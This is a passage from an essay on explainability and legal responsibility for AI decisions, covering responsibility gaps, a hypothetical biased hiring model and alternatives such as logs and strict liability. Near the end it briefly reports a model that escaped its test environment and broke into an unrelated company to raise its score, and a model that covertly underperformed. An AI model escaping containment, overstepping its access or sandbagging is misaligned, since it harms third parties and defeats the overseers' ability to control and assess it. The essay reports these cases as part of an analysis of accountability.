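Where this much discretion is legally unacceptable, Bordt and colleagues see no alternative to banning black-box models and requiring interpretable ones. They expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but know of no research that has tested this between parties with opposing interests. Some discretion would remain, since even a lender that uses a simple points table can sometimes choose which of two truthful reasons to give as the main one. But the applicant's lawyer could at least obtain the table and work out the other reason by hand.

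## Whether responsibility depends on explaining the model

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether courts and employers can hold people responsible without explaining the models they use. Some think an unexplained decision may leave nobody to blame, while others think the people who built and deployed the system are responsible however opaque it is. If courts and employers can assign responsibility without an explanation, banning black-box models would be a drastic remedy.

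### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for situations in which a machine learns and "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them (quoted in *The Start Button Problem*, 2025). We can blame a programmer who writes a bad rule, but if the machine forms its own rules from data and nobody could have predicted what it would do, it seems unfair to blame the programmer and pointless to blame the machine.

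*Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) relates the gap to two conditions for responsibility that go back to Aristotle. A person must control an action and must know what they are doing. An automated missile defence may leave no time for control, because it has to react before any person could. For knowledge, Aristotle's list of things a person may be ignorant of includes the instrument they are using. A judge who lengthens a sentence because of a risk score she cannot explain is ignorant of her instrument.

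*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts "fatalists" such as Matthias, who think nobody can close the responsibility gap, with "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope with it. The two camps may partly be talking about different things, since an insurer can compensate the victim of a crash even if nobody deserves blame for it.

### Reasons for the person in charge

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) proposes closing the responsibility gap by giving a person the final decision and an explanation to base it on. In the paper's example, hiring software excludes April, a Black woman, because of her race and sex. If the process is fully automated, no person decided to reject her, and the people who built or bought the software may have tested it properly and had no way to foresee this result. The software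 may even be the least biased system anyone could have built.

They give two reasons for wanting someone to blame anyway. The prospect of blame makes people more careful. Also, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, April was harmed by a system people set up, so she should be able to demand an apology and amends from someone.

Suppose the company therefore has Herbert, its human resources manager, approve each recommendation. He rejects April because accredited software recommended it, and he has no reason to suspect bias. He knows he is rejecting her but can't know he is discriminating against her, so Baum and colleagues conclude that he is responsible only for the rejection.

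His position is worse if he disagrees with the software. Say he had put April among his top three candidates and the software left her out. The software may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. He cannot tell which without an explanation, so choosing either his list or the software's would be arbitrary. If he could rely on the software only when its choices matched his own, there would be little point in consulting it.

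Baum and colleagues therefore want software to report which facts counted for or against a candidate, how strongly, and whether one fact cancelled another. They imagine that April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. The software treats the bribe both as cancelling the value of her degree and as evidence against her character. Herbert could learn from a counterfactual explanation that the software would have recommended April if there had been no bribe, but not that it had used the bribe in these two ways. He might accept one use and reject the other.

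Existing methods cannot reliably produce such reasons. Baum and colleagues suggest deriving them from a LIME-style approximation of the model, but LIME's results depend on its settings. A misleading explanation could be worse than none, because Herbert would think he had checked for bias. He could better test whether race or sex made the difference by resubmitting April's application with those details changed. That test would not settle whether his assessment of her qualifications or the software's was right, which is where reasons would help him most.

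Putting a person in charge can also direct blame at whoever is closest to the accident, as happened to the safety driver in Tempe. Baum and colleagues accept that companies may share responsibility, but a company could still use Herbert's signature to draw attention away from its choice of software. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) also questions how far explainability can solve problems of responsibility.

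Coeckelbergh focuses less on blame. He argues that people who use AI owe reasons to those it affects, and that a person, not the machine, should give them. The system only has to be transparent enough for that person to do so. In a later paper on AI agents, Baum, Kiener and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 2022 paper, also ask for an answer first and assign blame only if the answer is inadequate. This is a more realistic aim, since Herbert could explain why he relied on the software even if he couldn't explain its ranking. April could then judge whether relying on it was reasonable.

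The 2022 paper concedes that a responsibility gap may be tolerable when the stakes are low, when a person has no time to intervene, or when victims are compensated for having no one to blame. If driverless cars proved much safer than human drivers, insisting on a human decision could lead to more deaths.

### Following the human choices

Hilbert thinks the search for a gap should start with the deliberate choices people made at five stages, from setting the model's objective to monitoring it after release, rather than with the particular output, which nobody chose. Here is his scheme applied to April's case, with some invented details.

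| Stage | Who chooses | A choice that could have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Developer | Predicting which applicants resemble past successful employees |
| Training | Developer | Using records from companies that had hired few Black women |
| Deployment | Employer | Letting the software exclude applicants automatically |
| Use | Recruiter | Setting a high cut-off to save time |
| Monitoring | Employer | Never comparing rejection rates between groups |

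For each stage, Hilbert asks what the person intended, whether the choice caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of the responsibility follows. He accepts that perhaps nobody foresaw April's rejection. But a careful developer could have foreseen that such training data might disadvantage Black women, and Hilbert requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable.

Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. Suppose an ordinary die injures anyone who rolls the same number five times in a row. Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01%, which is right for one particular number, but the chance for any number is 1 in 1,296, or about 0.08%. If a million customers each roll the die five times, about 770 will be hurt. The manufacturer can't predict which ones, but it knows some will be, and it can change the design or warn people.

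The comparison with a die is a good answer to the claim that an unpredictable output excuses the developer. It is weaker for rare failures, because a die's odds are easy to calculate, while a model's developer has to estimate them from tests. If no reasonable amount of testing would have revealed a kind of harm, the answer to Hilbert's question is that the developer could not have foreseen it, and Matthias's responsibility gap returns. The law can still make the developer pay, as it does with the owner of a wild animal, but that liability does not depend on what the developer intended.

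Intention also matters less to the argument than Hilbert suggests. A developer who trains a model to predict the next word intends to produce a language model. If the model then generates text falsely accusing someone of a crime, the case against the developer depends on what they should have foreseen and prevented, which is ordinary negligence.

His approach works well for identifying who has to answer for a model's actions. In one of his examples, an operator wanted to measure what a model could do, so it switched off the model's safety classifiers and gave it a cybersecurity test. The model escaped its test environment and broke into an unrelated company, apparently to improve its score. The episode lasted four and a half days, and about 17,600 actions were recovered. Nobody had to look inside the model to find out who had set the objective and removed the safeguards.

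Hilbert admits that proving fault can be much harder. A claimant has to show what the company should have done differently. Because a model has billions of parameters and is trained on trillions of words, connecting one design choice to one harmful output takes expertise, and often access, that few claimants have. Hilbert sees this as a problem with the evidence, not with the concept of causation. He proposes presuming a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, which is a broader rule than the presumptions in EU product law. The company would then have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

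The presumption determines who loses if nobody can explain the model. It would at least give companies a reason to keep the evidence they need, some of which could come from comparing models. Hilbert reports scores from 0% for Grok 4 to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on a child-safety benchmark's measure of emotional grooming and manipulation, where higher scores are safer. OpenAI's models went from 8% for GPT-4o to 90% for GPT-5.2, then down to 77% for GPT-5.4. He concludes that companies choose how safe their models are. The scores are good evidence that a safer design was possible, but they cannot show that it would have prevented a particular child's injury. Hilbert discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI.

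### Justification in place of explanation

Górski distinguishes how someone reached a decision from the reasons that support it, pointing out that we don't ask judges to report which neurons fired while they decided a case. He thinks technical explanations describe only how a decision was reached, and that sending them to bank customers creates a "regulatory fiction", in which the bank formally complies with the law but the customer learns nothing useful. In one study he cites, even lawyers were unsure what to make of texts in which software had highlighted the passages that mattered most.

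Górski wants a bank to give the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that leads from them to the decision. He compares a bank that uses an outside credit score to a Polish court that hears an expert. The court may accept the expert's opinion, but it cannot justify its judgment just by saying that an expert has decided the matter.

Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, take a similar view of public authorities. They reply to Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who argue that administrative law requires the reasons an official actually considered. People can state such reasons when asked, but Sarid and Ben-Zvi think a black-box system has none. Slosser and Olsen answer that an official's private motives do not matter, because the law requires the institution's reasons. They think an AI system meets this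 requirement if it can produce reasons as good as a person's.

This is convincing when the law leaves only one correct answer. Suppose a benefit is available only to people who earn less than €1,500 a month, and an applicant who earns €1,700 is refused. The refusal is justified whatever produced it, and anyone can check it against her payslip.

The argument that written reasons are enough is much less convincing when several decisions would be lawful. Herbert could write an excellent justification for interviewing three other candidates, and it would read the same if the software had excluded April because of her race. Under discrimination law, the actual ground for a decision matters. EU courts can likewise annul an official decision if the authority used its powers for an improper purpose, however good the stated reasons. Slosser and Olsen recognise the danger of persuasive but false explanations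 and rely on strong institutions to guard against it. But a reviewer who sees only the written reasons may be unable to detect a hidden one.

Language models make this problem worse, because they can write a plausible defence of almost any decision. Górski suggests using them to draft justifications, with a layer of logical rules to limit invented claims. These rules might catch a false statement about an applicant's income but miss a true statement that had nothing to do with the refusal.

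A duty to justify decisions can still expose a bad one when nobody can write a justification for it. Górski recounts that in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials accepted the results of opaque risk-assessment tools because the "computer said so", and the tools contributed to discrimination against families. If officials had had to state a lawful ground for suspecting each family, some would have found that they had none. A named person would also have had to sign each accusation.

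### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018) that we may hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because we overestimate how transparent people are. They review evidence that human decision-making also has serious transparency problems. Slosser and Olsen add that people often invent explanations for their behaviour afterwards. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), Peters points out that some uncertainty about conclusions is inevitable even in entirely human science.

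Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces the argument to two premises before rejecting it. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent. The second premise is easy to doubt. If people and machines both make harmful decisions for reasons nobody can discover, we might demand more of both, starting with whichever is easier to improve.

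An AI system is in some respects easier to examine than a person. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that it can store its inputs and steps exactly, and that examiners can run it again, which they can't do with a human manager. A higher standard of explanation may be fair for AI systems because they can meet it more easily. But people can usually give some explanation without having prepared one, while software can do so only if its designers arranged in advance to keep the necessary data.

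There are other reasons to treat human and algorithmic decisions differently. An employer can question, discipline or dismiss a biased manager. A manager decides only the applications that reach his desk, while one hiring model may reject the same kind of applicant at hundreds of companies. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* also defends higher standards for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

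The law holds people to different standards of explanation. In the United States, a judge has to explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend, at least for now, requiring an explanation from AI wherever the law would require one from a person. A company could not then avoid explaining a decision by leaving it to software, but it would not have to explain every trivial output. The double-standard argument is strongest against demands for a complete account of a model's workings, since no human decision-maker could give such an account of their own brain. It is a poor reason to refuse a test that takes minutes, such as rerunning April's application.

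### What other evidence can prove

Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare explanation with mathematical guarantees and with statistics on a system's overall performance. Courts and regulators can also use liability rules and ordinary records.

| Alternative | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical guarantee | The system follows a specified rule in every case the proof covers | Whether the rule was a good one |
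| Statistics on outcomes | How often the system fails, and for whom | Usually, why it failed in a particular case |
| Strict liability | Who has to pay | Whether anyone was careless |
| Logs | What the system received and did, and when people intervened | Why the system responded as it did |
| Test records | What the developer knew before release | Whether a known weakness caused this harm |
| Documentation | The intended use and the warnings given | Whether the description was accurate |

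A mathematical guarantee is the best of these when available. A lottery can be proved fair even if nobody can explain why a particular number came up. But few people could write an exact rule for a good hiring decision or safe driving, so there is usually no precise claim to prove.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues state that statistics cannot assign blame for a particular decision. That is a little too strong, because civil courts work with probabilities. Suppose one version of a driving system crashes twice in every million trips and a cheaper version, used in the same conditions, crashes five times. About three of every five crashes with the cheaper version would not have happened with the first. If nothing else is known about a crash with the cheaper version, there is therefore a 60% chance that using that version caused the victim's injury. Courts are often reluctant to decide a case on such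 a figure alone, but Hilbert mentions an American scheme for radiation exposure that pays compensation once the exposure is as likely as not to have caused the harm.

Statistics can also justify using a model in the first place. Huang and Grote explain that experts establish a model's reliability from its track record, without needing to know how it works. The record can be misleading if conditions change after testing, or if the model relied on a quirk of the test data. It also supports only the use of the model in general, which does little for someone who received a wrong decision. Developers can publish the record in a model card, a short document on a model's performance and design, but applicants have to trust the experts who checked it.

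Strict liability helps victims the most and gives companies a financial reason to prevent accidents. Compensation funds can avoid even the dispute over causation. Hilbert reports that about 60% of the awards from the American vaccine fund come from settlements that don't determine whether the vaccine caused the injury. Recipients get their money without a long trial, but nobody can learn from the settlements whether the vaccine needs changing.

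Logs, tests and documentation are the most useful evidence about people's conduct, when they exist. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that courts can already draw conclusions against a party that fails to produce information it should have had, or penalise unreasonable record-keeping. Developers who expected this would have good reason to store the data behind each decision.

### What is lost if the model stays unexplained

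None of these alternatives necessarily shows how to prevent a repeat. Suppose the employer pays April compensation, and statistics confirm that its software rejects Black women twice as often as other equally qualified applicants. The employer can stop using the software, but the developer needs to know what to change. If the developer removes postcodes but the model was relying on university names, the next version will discriminate in the same way. An attribution, or running the model on a series of altered applications, could point to the input responsible, and further tests could confirm it.

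Explaining behaviour in this way doesn't always require examining the model's internals. Anthropic reran its cybersecurity incidents and learned that clear prohibitions usually restrained Mythos 5 better than proof that its target was real. If Anthropic had only repaired the internet configuration, it would not have learned this, and the model might have behaved the same way the next time it reached a real system. OpenAI, by contrast, never found the exact cause of GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance. It can test later models for the same problem, but it has not identified a specific fault to remove from their training.

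Makers of similar products also need an explanation of the harm. A payment under strict liability establishes that one product caused it, but not why, so they can't tell from the payment alone whether their products have the same fault.

Coeckelbergh gives the families of those killed in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example of people left without an answer. Investigators later found that flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because it relied on a single faulty sensor. The families could have received compensation without that finding, but the finding gave them an answer, and Boeing redesigned the software to compare two sensors. The software used conventional rules that engineers could read. If it had been a neural network, they would have had to search for the fault by experiment and might not have found it.
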